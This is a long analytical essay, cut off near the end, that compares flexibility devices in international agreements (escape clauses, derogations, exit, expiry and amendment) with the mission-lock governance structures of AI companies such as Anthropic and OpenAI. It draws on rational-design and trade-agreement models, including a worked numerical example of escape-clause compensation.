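# Escape clauses and flexibility provisions in international agreements as a model for corporate mission locks

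## How treaties and company charters allow for change

Flexibility provisions are terms that let a party to an agreement lawfully do less than it promised or change the promise itself. Treaties usually contain several. For example, a country may temporarily restore a tariff when imports ruin one of its industries, or leave an arms treaty after giving notice. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted comparable terms. Their founders set up legal arrangements to hold the company to a public mission and included a procedure for changing those arrangements later.

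Both practices raise the question of whether a promise with a lawful way out binds more durably than one without, or does not bind at all. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* gives reasons for both answers. A government that is unsure about the future will sign more readily if it can adjust its commitment when things go badly, much as people accept a risk more readily when they can insure against it. Once the treaty is in force, though, that government is tempted to use the same term whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and its partners, expecting this, put less effort into keeping their own side. Much depends on which of several designs the drafters choose for the way out.

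### The devices in treaties

Provisions for change differ in whether the change is temporary or permanent, whether one party can make it alone or needs the others to agree, and whether the party must first meet some condition.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend concessions it has negotiated without violating or abrogating the agreement. The classic example is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that led to the World Trade Organization. A country that had agreed to lower its trade barriers could decide on its own to raise them again temporarily if, "as a result of unforeseen developments", imports did "serious injury" to its producers. But it then had to compensate the countries whose exports it restricted. A country that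 restored a tariff on steel, for example, might lower a barrier on another product. If it didn't compensate them, the exporting countries could withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own. Rosendorff and Milner point out that other trade laws let countries restrict imports without owing compensation. For example, a country that accuses an exporter of unfair pricing can impose an antidumping duty.

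A derogation, a close relative of the escape clause, is a declared, temporary suspension of some treaty rights during an emergency, found mainly in human rights law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, lets a government suspend certain rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must notify the other parties and may never suspend some rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery. Nobody receives compensation for the suspension. According to Helfer, the safeguards against abuse are limits, notification and international review.

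*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) cites a random sample of 149 international agreements in which 24 percent of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of the economic ones. The economic figure seems low given Rosendorff and Milner's statement that almost all trade agreements have some form of safeguard. But trade agreements are only one kind of economic agreement, and Rosendorff and Milner count a wide range of devices as safeguards, which may explain the difference.

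An exit clause lets a party leave the agreement for good. This too is one party's decision, and Helfer reports that the large majority of exit clauses require no justification, only advance notice, most often of six or twelve months. In a sample of 142 treaties that he cites, 60 percent had an exit clause. Some treaties bar exit for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, a state that announces its withdrawal while it is in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after one side has left. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law presumes that states may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

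When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, which is a declaration that some term will not apply to it. The state decides this alone, and the exception lasts until the state withdraws it. Koremenos and colleagues mention the treaties on prisoners of war, to which states can file reservations when they ratify. Other treaties are stricter. The 1989 protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which abolishes the death penalty, permits only a reservation that keeps the penalty for the most serious military crimes in wartime.

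The two remaining devices are collective, and the first is an expiry date. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) gives the example of commodity agreements, treaties that regulate trade in a single raw product. These typically lapse after five to seven years, even if no emergency has occurred, and the members must renegotiate them if they want to continue. An expiry date shifts the burden of action to the states that want to keep the agreement, since the others can simply wait.

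An amendment route is a procedure, with its own voters and thresholds, for changing the rules permanently. Article 108 of the United Nations Charter requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two thirds of the members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendment then binds every member, including those that voted against it. A minority can block change if the threshold is high, as can a single state if it has a veto.

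Political scientists divide these devices into two types. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson describes adaptive flexibility, such as an escape clause, which lets certain parties depart from the rules while the institution stays the same. Transformative flexibility, such as amendment or renegotiation, lets the institution change for everyone. Thompson connects each type with a kind of uncertainty. An escape clause addresses the worry that trouble will strike one member and spare the rest. If members worry instead that everyone may be wrong about the problem, an escape clause isn't enough and they need some way to rewrite the rules.

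### Participation, depth and compliance

Whether a device has helped depends on what one measures. *Participation* is how many parties accept a commitment, and which ones. *Depth* is how far the commitment requires them to change what they would otherwise have done. *Compliance* is whether their conduct matches the rules as they stand, so a party that lawfully uses an exception is complying.

An invented case shows how these can differ. Ten countries fish the same sea, and without a treaty each would catch 100 tonnes a year. A first draft of the treaty caps each country's catch at 60 tonnes and has no escape clause. Six countries sign. In a bad year for fishing towns, two of the six ignore the cap and catch their usual 100 tonnes. The other four each leave 40 tonnes in the water, so the treaty saves 160 tonnes, and four of the six signatories comply.

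A second draft adds an escape clause. A country that can document a collapse in its fishing towns' income may catch 80 tonnes for one year, provided it catches 20 tonnes less than its cap the next year. Nine countries sign this version. In the bad year, three use the clause and together save 60 tonnes, while the other six keep to 60 tonnes each and together save 240. All nine have complied, and the total saved is 300 tonnes. The treaty is slightly shallower than the first draft because it demands less in a bad year, but it protects nearly twice as many fish.

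Finally, if the treaty drops the condition and the repayment, a country may exceed the cap by any amount simply by announcing it. All ten countries sign, since signing doesn't restrict them, and all ten comply. Participation and compliance are at their maximum, but the treaty's depth is zero because each country still catches 100 tonnes, as it would have anyway.

With a different set of countries, the escape clause might have attracted no new members and only made the treaty less demanding for the original six. The third version shows that we can learn little about a commitment from a long list of members and a clean record of compliance unless we also know what it required. Negotiators who care most about depth can make the opposite trade-off by leaving out flexibility and admitting only the few states that already want strict rules, which gives them a demanding treaty with few members.

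### Mission locks

As the AI company Anthropic explained in 2023, only shareholders may elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary American company, and the directors choose and oversee the chief executive. The company's charter, its basic legal document, sets out the classes of shares and what each may vote on. Founders can write a mission into the charter, but if later shareholders can vote to change it, the mission is secure only while those shareholders support it.

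A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated public purpose. One possible component is incorporation as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic adopted this form in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, but judged it insufficient by itself. The form gives directors room to put the public first, but makes them answerable only to shareholders if they decline to.

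The second component is therefore a mission guardian, a person or body that has power over the company and whose job is to protect the mission rather than investors' returns. Fortune (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as pairing a public benefit corporation with such a guardian.

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested. They hold a special class of shares that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that its founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters.

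OpenAI's guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. It controls the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC, and shares its mission, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain says it can also halt the release of a model.

A safety policy is a company's published rules on the tests and safeguards it will apply to powerful AI models. It does not have to be in the charter, and the company can ordinarily change it without shareholder approval. The policy may include a competitor exception, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one.

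### Matching the two sets of devices

The designers of Anthropic's trust reasoned somewhat like treaty drafters. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they built in ways to amend the arrangement because it was so new. Anthropic remarked that people rarely get such a thing right on the first try. In Thompson's terms this is a case for transformative flexibility, because the fear is that the whole design may be mistaken. The 2023 arrangement included a "failsafe" that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. A competitor exception is adaptive by comparison, since the rule remains in place while one company departs from it.

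Other pairs are harder to find. The closest equivalent to a reservation is probably a limit set on the guardian's powers from the outset. For example, Morley and colleagues note that the trustees may request information from the company, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to keep customers' data confidential. The founders' special voting shares are the counterpart to an expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, Anthropic has already settled how shareholders will elect the board once most of the founders and those shares are gone.

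| Treaty device | Nearest corporate counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Supermajority vote of shareholders to change the guardian's powers | Good in form: permanent, collective, with a high threshold. But the public, which the mission is supposed to benefit, has no vote. |
| Escape clause | Competitor exception in a safety policy | Partial. Both depend on an outside event, but no injured partner can demand compensation or retaliate. |
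| Reservation | Limit on the guardian's powers from the start | Partial. A reservation excuses one state and leaves the others' duties whole; this limit weakens the only guardian there is. |
| Derogation | Board decision to suspend a safeguard in an emergency | Bad. Human rights bodies can review a government's emergency; a company may be the only judge of its own. |
| Expiry date with renegotiation | Special voting shares that lapse when founders leave | Bad. The shares lapse, but nobody has to strike a new bargain, because the replacement rules already exist. |
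| Exit clause | Vote to abolish the guardian or give up public benefit status | Bad. A treaty with many members survives one departure; a company's promise does not survive its own. |

The last pair is the most misleading, because "exit" sounds like the same act in treaties and charters. When one state leaves a treaty among fifty, the other forty-nine go on cooperating, and the state that left may regret losing their cooperation. In a mission lock, only one party makes a promise. Abolishing the lock looks more like ending a two-party treaty, which ends when either side withdraws, except that the public on the other side never signed anything and has no right to notice. The trustees do have that right. Anthropic's charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions that could materially alter the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026)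 presumes that this notice is meant to give the trustees time to stop such actions through the directors they elect.

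## The case that a controlled way out makes a commitment last

Many political scientists and economists who study treaties as bargains between self-interested governments argue that a promise lasts longer if the agreement lets a government break it occasionally, provided it accepts a penalty. Sooner or later, they reason, every government faces pressure at home that it can't resist. If the agreement gives it no lawful way to respond, the government breaks the rules, its partners retaliate, and cooperation ends even though all of them would have preferred to continue. Rosendorff and Milner turned this reasoning into a mathematical model of trade agreements. Economists have since amended the model in ways that matter to anyone drafting an escape clause.

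### A model of tariffs under political pressure

In the model, two countries trade a single good, and each country has one firm that produces it. Each government sets a tariff in every period. It cares about consumers, who want low prices, about its tariff revenue, and about the profits of its country's firm. Those profits rise with the government's own tariff and fall with the other country's. The weight the government gives to them represents political pressure.

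This puts the two governments in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Both do better when both keep tariffs low than when both keep them high, but each does best of all by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its tariff low. Both would therefore raise their tariffs if they met only once. But if they meet repeatedly, each can promise to keep its tariff low until the other cheats and to keep it high forever after. The prospect of losing all future cooperation may then outweigh the gain from cheating today. This depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values next period's benefits compared with this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

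In each period chance sets a new level of pressure for each government. A collapse in prices might raise it, or a new technology, or a change in the rules on campaign finance. Each government knows how much pressure it faces today. It doesn't know how much its partner faces, and neither of them knows what will come later. A rigid agreement therefore survives only if the threat of losing cooperation deters cheating in the worst period that could ever occur. That requires a discount factor greater than

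B ÷ (C − N + B)

where B is the largest gain a government could ever make by cheating for one period, C is its average payoff per period when both cooperate, and N is its average payoff when neither does. If B is very large, few governments are patient enough to meet the condition, and the agreement will eventually collapse.

An escape clause lets each government openly raise its tariff for one period if it accepts a penalty that the two governments set when they made the agreement. The partner doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself later, and both return to low tariffs in the next period.

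Under mild pressure, a government would gain less from a higher tariff than it would lose by using the escape clause, so it keeps its promise. Under heavier pressure, it accepts that loss and uses the clause. It cheats only if it would lose more by using the clause than staying in the agreement is worth.

Nobody has to force the government to bear the penalty for escaping, because refusing would turn a lawful escape into cheating and lose the government all future cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner therefore give the international institution the modest job of checking that the government has borne the penalty and telling the other governments.

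If the penalty for using an escape clause is too high, no government uses it, and the first severe shock ends the agreement just as if the clause didn't exist. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time. The agreement then never breaks down, but tariffs are hardly lower than they would have been without an agreement, so durability by itself is a poor measure of success.

### A worked example

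A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large these effects can be. Two countries have promised each other low tariffs, and each receives 3 in every period in which both keep the promise. A country that breaks its promise gains an extra 1 in normal times and an extra 21 in hard times, and its partner loses 3 either way. Each country has a 5 percent chance of hard times in each period, independently of the other. The discount factor is 0.9, which makes a steady income of 1 per period worth 10 in total. An unlawful breach ends cooperation permanently.

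With no agreement, both countries raise tariffs in every period. Each gains an average of 2 from its own tariff (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21) and loses 3 from its partner's. Each country therefore receives 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 per period, which is worth 20 in total.

Under a rigid agreement, both countries keep their promise in normal times. The discount factor would have to be at least 21 ÷ (3 − 2 + 21), or about 0.955, to deter a breach in hard times. At 0.9, a country in hard times takes the 21 and the agreement ends. While the agreement lasts, each country receives an average of 3.9 per period: the basic 3, plus a 5 percent chance of gaining 21, minus a 5 percent chance of losing 3. But in any period there is a 9.75 percent chance that at least one country meets hard times and ends the agreement. The agreement's value V to each country therefore satisfies V = 3.9 + 0.9 × (0.9025 × V + 0.0975 × 20),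 which gives about 30.1. The agreement lasts about ten periods on average.

Now suppose that a country may lawfully raise its tariff if it pays its partner 3 in compensation. In normal times it won't, since it would pay 3 to gain 1. In hard times it pays 3 to gain 21, and its partner loses nothing overall. The average is again 3.9 per period, but this time nothing ends the agreement, so it is worth 39.

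The compensation could be any amount from 1 to about 17.1, not just 3. Below 1, both countries will use the escape clause in every period, and the agreement will be worth 20, the same as no agreement, even though nobody has violated it. The upper limit is what a country loses by cheating, 0.9 × (39 − 20). Above that limit, a country in hard times would rather cheat than pay, and the agreement's value drops back to 30.1. The upper limit assumes that each country trusts the other to use the clause. A country that expects its partner to cheat in hard times has less future cooperation to protect, so it will cheat at a lower level of compensation.

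In Rosendorff and Milner's game, the escaping government bears a cost, but its partner doesn't receive it as compensation. If the 3 in the example disappeared in the same way, each country would average 3.75 per period, for a total of 37.5, and the highest workable price would fall to about 11.8. The exact level of compensation hardly matters within the workable range, because it moves value from one country to the other and each will pay about as often as it is paid. A cost that nobody receives is a waste, so in the example it should be only just high enough to discourage escape in normal times.

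| Arrangement | What a country does in hard times | Value to each country |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Raises its tariff, as it does in every period | 20 |
| Escape clause with compensation below 1 | Escapes, as it does in every period | 20 |
| Rigid agreement | Breaches, which ends cooperation | 30.1 |
| Escape clause with a cost of 3 that nobody receives | Escapes, then returns to its promise | 37.5 |
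| Escape clause with compensation of 3 | Escapes, then returns to its promise | 39 |

An escape clause adds value even when the agreement is in no danger of collapse. Two countries that never raised their tariffs would receive 3 per period, worth 30 in total, which is less than the 39 they would receive with the clause. They would be giving up chances to gain 21 while harming the partner by only 3. Rosendorff and Milner compare this to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that the law should let people break a contract and pay damages when performing it would cost more than it is worth. The comparison depends on the harm being small enough to compensate. If a breach harmed the partner by 25, full compensation would exceed the gain of 21 and nobody would use the clause.

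### What the model shows about durability and agreement

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause makes cooperation more durable if using it carries a moderate cost and governments are unsure what pressures they will face at home. They also show that two governments bargaining over the cost in advance would choose a workable one. Their proof assumes that the two countries are identical, so both want whatever cost makes the agreement most valuable. If the countries differed, a government that can withstand its domestic lobbies would want a high cost, while one that gives in easily would want a low one. Rosendorff and Milner leave the question of how such governments would bargain to later research.

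They also claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that the longer a deal will last, the more each side stands to gain from better terms, so both sides bargain harder and may take longer to agree. An escape clause reduces this problem because a government that accepts slightly worse terms isn't stuck with them in every future period. Neither side knows which will need the clause more, so both also have less reason to fight over it.

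Formally, the claim is that governments can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however impatient they are, if the penalty for escape is low enough. But Rosendorff and Milner count a period of lawful escape as cooperation. In the worked example, though, if the discount factor is below about 0.34, future cooperation is worth less than 1 to either country, so any penalty high enough to discourage casual use is also too high for a country in hard times to accept. The clause helps countries that are fairly patient but not patient enough for a rigid agreement, which in the example means discount factors between about 0.34 and 0.955.

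Rosendorff and Milner's evidence is mostly about what governments must give up to use an escape clause. Governments invoked Article XIX, the GATT escape clause, about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which, unlike the escape clause, require no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Some pressed exporting countries into voluntary export restraints, under which the exporter limits its own sales and keeps the profit from the resulting higher prices. GATT officials wanted governments to return to the escape clause. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments therefore banned export restraints and made the escape clause less onerous by removing exporters' right to retaliate during its first three years of use.

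These figures fit the prediction that governments prefer less burdensome escapes. They don't isolate the effect of compensation, because Article XIX also required the strictest proof of injury. They also don't show that the clause kept GATT together, a question later researchers have studied with statistical tests.

Exchange rates provide more direct examples of both kinds of failure, though only a few. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency in the event of a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that even economists could not define precisely. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments invoked it often and cooperation suffered. The later European Exchange Rate Mechanism had the opposite problem. Its members became less willing to let one another change their rates as monetary union approached, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left.

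### Rationing and proof

Economists have studied two ways to discourage abuse of an escape clause besides putting a price on its use. One is to limit how often a party may escape, and the other is to make the party show that it really needs to. Pelc's *Making and bending international rules* describes the general problem as how to allow the flexibility that treaties need while preventing its abuse.

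Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, show what happens without any such control. In their model, as in the WTO, governments promise to keep each tariff at or below a cap. Only the government itself knows how much political pressure it faces. An escape clause that governments can use freely amounts to a second, higher cap for exceptional times. Any government that wants a tariff above the lower cap will say that times are exceptional, and nobody can prove otherwise. The higher cap becomes the only one that matters, so the escape clause gives governments nothing they couldn't get from a single cap at that level.

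Bagwell and Staiger find that payments can solve the problem if they rise in the right way with the tariff a government imposes, and if governments are patient enough. Each government will then choose the tariff that is best for the two countries together. A government under mild pressure won't exaggerate, because the higher tariff isn't worth the higher payment. GATT never required such cash payments, although the profits exporters kept under voluntary export restraints worked somewhat like them. Bagwell and Staiger are therefore wary of the WTO's decision to drop compensation for the first three years.

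The same WTO agreement, however, rations the escape clause. A government that has used it to protect an industry must wait as long as that protection lasted before using it for the same industry again. Bagwell and Staiger model a simple version in which a government that escapes in one period can't escape in the next. Escaping now means giving up the chance to escape if the next period turns out to be worse, so a government will save its turn under mild pressure and use it under severe pressure. This requires no compensation, and nobody has to judge whether the government is telling the truth.

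They prove that such a limit improves on a single cap only under fairly narrow conditions. Governments must be patient, the higher cap must be only slightly above the lower one, and every level of political pressure within the possible range must be equally likely. Rationing also brings back some of the rigidity that the escape clause was meant to remove. In the worked example, a country that met hard times twice in a row could not use the clause the second time. It would cheat, because it would gain 21 by doing so and future cooperation would be worth only about 17. Rationing therefore suits short, rare troubles better than persistent ones.

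Requiring proof instead reduces the secrecy that makes abuse possible. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (2017), Beshkar and Bond assume that a government can reveal its true situation to its partners only through an expensive investigation. Similarly, a government that wants to use the WTO's escape clause must investigate and show that imports have injured an industry or threaten to. In their model, a government may choose any tariff below its cap without explanation. To go above the cap, it must pay for the investigation, and is then allowed the tariff that is best for both countries together in the circumstances it has proved.

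In this model, when proof costs less, the best agreement has lower caps, or at least no higher ones. If proof is expensive, the cap has to leave room for governments that face real pressure but can't justify the cost of an investigation, and every other government can use that room too. As the cost falls, more of those governments can use the escape procedure instead, so the basic promise can be stricter.

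Beshkar and Bond also find that the agreement should reject some true claims. A government would like to escape whenever its own benefit exceeds the cost of the investigation, but it ignores the harm its tariff does to others. The best threshold for both countries is therefore higher than the one that government would choose. They compare this to the WTO's requirement of "serious" injury, under which moderate injury to an industry doesn't qualify.

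The more harm a country can do with its tariff, the less freedom it should have below its cap. A large importer can push down world prices with its tariff, which shifts part of the cost to foreign exporters. Beshkar and Bond conclude that such a country should generally have a low cap and have to prove it needs relief before exceeding it, whereas a small importer can have a high cap and choose its own tariff below it. Similarly, in the WTO, caps were lower and escapes more frequent where the importer had more power over prices. In a sample of 106 members in 2007, countries had set their tariffs below their caps for 54 percent of products, but those products accounted for only 22 percent of import value.

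All this assumes that an investigation uncovers the truth. But a government investigates its own country's industry, and its partners may dispute the result. The truth may also be hard to establish if governments rarely have a single motive. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) disputes the view that exceptions are a safety valve for overwhelming political pressure, arguing that trade policies emerge from bargains between groups with different aims. If an industry that wants protection joins forces with environmental campaigners, for example, it is hard to say what the resulting tariff is for.

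In an earlier article, *Seeking Escape* (2009), Pelc found that under GATT and the WTO compensation gradually faded from practice and a duty to justify the escape took its place. This is awkward for Rosendorff and Milner's model as a description of how the trade system holds together, since the most obvious cost of escape would be a payment to the injured exporters. It does less damage to the broader claim that escape must be difficult in some way, because an investigation is expensive too. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the WTO may have relied on its stronger courts to establish whether an escape was justified, in place of the older financial deterrent.

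The shift also matters for mission locks, which have no injured partner to compensate. A company could still limit how often it relaxes a safety policy, or publish evidence that an exception applies. Both methods would need someone who can detect abuse and penalize the company for it. In the trade models, that is the other government, which can end cooperation.

### Expiry dates and renegotiation

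Related research explains when governments prefer to change the rules themselves, through an expiry date or renegotiation. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* is the opening article of the project to which Rosendorff and Milner contributed. It proposes that agreements will contain more flexibility when governments are less certain about future conditions or disagree more sharply about how to divide the gains. A government that dislikes its share may still sign if it can renegotiate it later.

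The project's eight case studies mostly supported both ideas. Koremenos and colleagues report that all five studies that looked for a link between flexibility and uncertainty found one, as did three of the four that looked for a link between flexibility and disputes over shares. But one of the five was Rosendorff and Milner's own article, and the organisers had asked contributors to take up only the ideas most relevant to their cases. More importantly, the studies examine why governments include flexibility, and an agreement can include an escape clause for the reasons the theory gives and still collapse.

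Koremenos has developed the argument furthest for agreements with an expiry date. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, governments don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains between them, but they learn from experience. The greater this initial uncertainty, the more they benefit from a short agreement that they can renegotiate once they know more. Noise, meaning variation in results that has nothing to do with the agreement, makes this learning harder. If a country's exports fall after it signs, the cause may be the agreement or a bad harvest. When governments can't tell which, they learn little from waiting and have less reason to go through a second round of talks.

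The Antarctic Treaty follows this logic but does not expire. It was hardest to change in its first thirty years, while the parties were still learning how it worked. During that period they met regularly and could change the treaty only by unanimous consent. After that, any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

The most detailed case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted quotas that could change. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that they could not have settled the dispute if the quotas had been permanent. A limited term let both groups accept a division they expected to revisit, and they altered it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent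 to 30.8 percent over that time. The United States, the most important importer, probably wouldn't have joined a permanent agreement either. It disliked interfering with markets and took part because it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War.

Koremenos uses the case to criticise research that treats a treaty's lifespan as a sign of how serious the commitment was. Each coffee agreement ended after a few years, but the cooperation lasted about a quarter of a century. A statistical study that recorded every expiry as a failure would not capture this continuity. In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements, more than half had a limited duration, and many of those led to another agreement.

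Permanence can also be a sign that a treaty requires little. Koremenos argues that the United States changed its usual conduct more under the temporary coffee agreements than under the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which it could ratify partly because the terms required so little change.

This kind of explanation risks fitting any outcome. Koremenos regards the end of the coffee quotas as a success because prices had recovered, the Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. If both renewal and expiry count as success, it is hard to say what would count as failure. A fair test would require stating in advance what problem an agreement was supposed to solve, then checking whether the parties let it lapse before they had solved it.

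Supporters of flexibility also disagree about which device is better. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement takes much more effort than using an escape clause and is less likely to succeed. Koremenos would answer that the two address different problems. An escape clause can help a coffee exporter through one bad year, but not a country whose production has doubled and whose quota is permanently too small. Haftel and Thompson (2018) likewise argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments reopen investment treaties when they learn something new about the consequences of their commitments.

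### When flexibility fails by the theory's own account

Koremenos and colleagues make this case, but they predict less flexibility in agreements with many members. Each member has a reason to interpret an escape clause more broadly than its drafters intended, because it receives the whole benefit of escaping while the others share the damage. When an agreement comes up for renegotiation, any member can withhold its consent to demand a larger share. Both temptations grow with the number of members, and the talks become slower and more expensive. For example, commodity agreements among around forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven G7 economies.

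Large groups can give a central body the job of monitoring escapes or adjusting the rules. It is unclear whether Rosendorff and Milner's results hold in such groups. Koremenos and colleagues ask whether members could still distinguish lawful escapes from cheating if many of them were escaping at once, and whether they would still carry out the threat to punish cheaters. The model depends on that threat, because if members would rather forgive a cheater than lose its cooperation, no government has a reason to give something up for a lawful escape.

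Flexibility is also a poor choice when each side's benefit depends on the other's exact performance. In their study of environmental agreements for the project, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach consider rivers and other cases in which one country pollutes and another suffers. The country downstream may pay the one upstream a specific amount for a specific reduction in pollution. If either could do less whenever it came under pressure, the other would lose its reason to take part. Mitchell and Keilbach expect such countries to choose binding and precise rules.

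Some fields may have little need for escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had none, although some of them let a country leave after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands at home over arms control than over trade, because the public is less organised on the subject and the armed forces, which care most, often help to negotiate the terms. They infer this from the absence of escape clauses, not from any measurement of domestic pressure. Governments might equally leave escape clauses out of arms treaties because a temporary violation could do permanent harm.

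The theory is weakest on events that nobody imagined. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments don't know how much pressure they will face next year, but they know how likely each level of pressure is. They can therefore set a penalty in advance that deters casual use of the escape clause but is still worth accepting in a crisis. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected that the whole project treats uncertainty this way, as a set of known possibilities with known odds. Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism as valid but reply that governments rarely build elaborate institutions before they understand the problem. They cite the early negotiations on global warming, in which governments spent years agreeing on what the problem was before they made much progress on rules.

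## The case that a way out empties the commitment

Governments keep most of their treaty promises, and in the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, took this as good news. They argued that governments rarely break treaties on purpose, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. They concluded that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the record can't support this conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to sign.

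They compare the mistake to one a school board member might make about orchestras. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears similarly few mistakes in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may be choosing easier music. Governments likewise put little effort into negotiating treaties they expect to break, so a good compliance record may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep.

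An invented case shows that compliance can be a poor measure of a treaty's effect. Ten countries each release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A cheaper substitute has become available, and each country would switch to save money, cutting its emissions to 70 tonnes a year within five years. They sign a treaty that caps each of them at 75. Five years later, their combined annual emissions have fallen by 300 tonnes and all ten comply, but the treaty caused none of the reduction. If they had agreed to a cap of 50 and each had reached only 60, all ten would be in breach, yet the treaty would have prevented 100 tonnes of pollution a year. An exit clause in the first treaty would have gone unused, and an observer might wrongly take that as proof that exit clauses are harmless.

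Downs and colleagues think the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came close to this. They cite economists who concluded that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies that expect a treaty may cut early because of it.

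### Why deeper promises need stronger enforcement

In the model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. Deeper promised cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase the benefit of the agreement. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

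Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in trade, where enforcement grew as the promises became deeper. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments founded the WTO, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The change was more dramatic for oil tankers, which discharged from three to thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed between 1954 and 1978. A new agreement then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But inspecting a tank is also much easier than catching a ship discharging oil at sea, so better monitoring may have contributed as much as punishment.

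The late Cold War arms treaties are harder for the theory to explain, because some required deep cuts and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties look deep only when compared with the conduct of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. They may be right, but a critic could dismiss almost any inconvenient treaty by choosing a different baseline.

The article is about punishment, but its argument extends easily to escape clauses. If deep promises depend on the threat of punishment, a clause that lets a party lawfully avoid punishment limits how deep those promises can be. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to leave the League of Nations before the Second World War and so avoided even its mild sanctions.

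### Turning breaches into compliance

According to Helfer, flexibility provisions let governments "adjust their commitments instead of violating them". He regards this as an advantage, but a sceptic can call it relabelling. Suppose a government raises a tariff above the promised level in three years out of twenty. Under a rigid treaty, it has complied 85 percent of the time. If the treaty has an escape clause that requires nothing in return, the same conduct counts as complying 100 percent of the time, though foreign exporters lose the same sales. Critics of Anthropic's trust have similarly complained that shareholders could remove its powers without breaking any rule.

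Rosendorff and Milner would say that this comparison leaves out the other seventeen years, when cooperation is safer if the tariffs were lawful. They add that a government using an escape clause may have to restructure the industry it is protecting, which should make it less likely to use the clause again.

To tell which side is right, a researcher would have to look at the tariffs themselves, whether or not they were lawful. If the clause only relabels breaches, governments will depart from their promises as often and for as long as they did without it. If Rosendorff and Milner are right, departures will be shorter and fewer of them will lead to trade wars. On human rights, Helfer cites a study by Eric Neumayer which found that autocracies, but not democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies. The same clause may therefore be a cover for breaches by some governments but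 not by others.

### Attracting parties that never meant to comply

A promise is useful to outsiders partly because they can learn from it about the party making it. Martin (2017) argues in *International institutions* that these institutions can impose only limited penalties on members that break their promises. But they can also place burdens on governments that want to join, and a government that accepts those burdens shows that it is serious.

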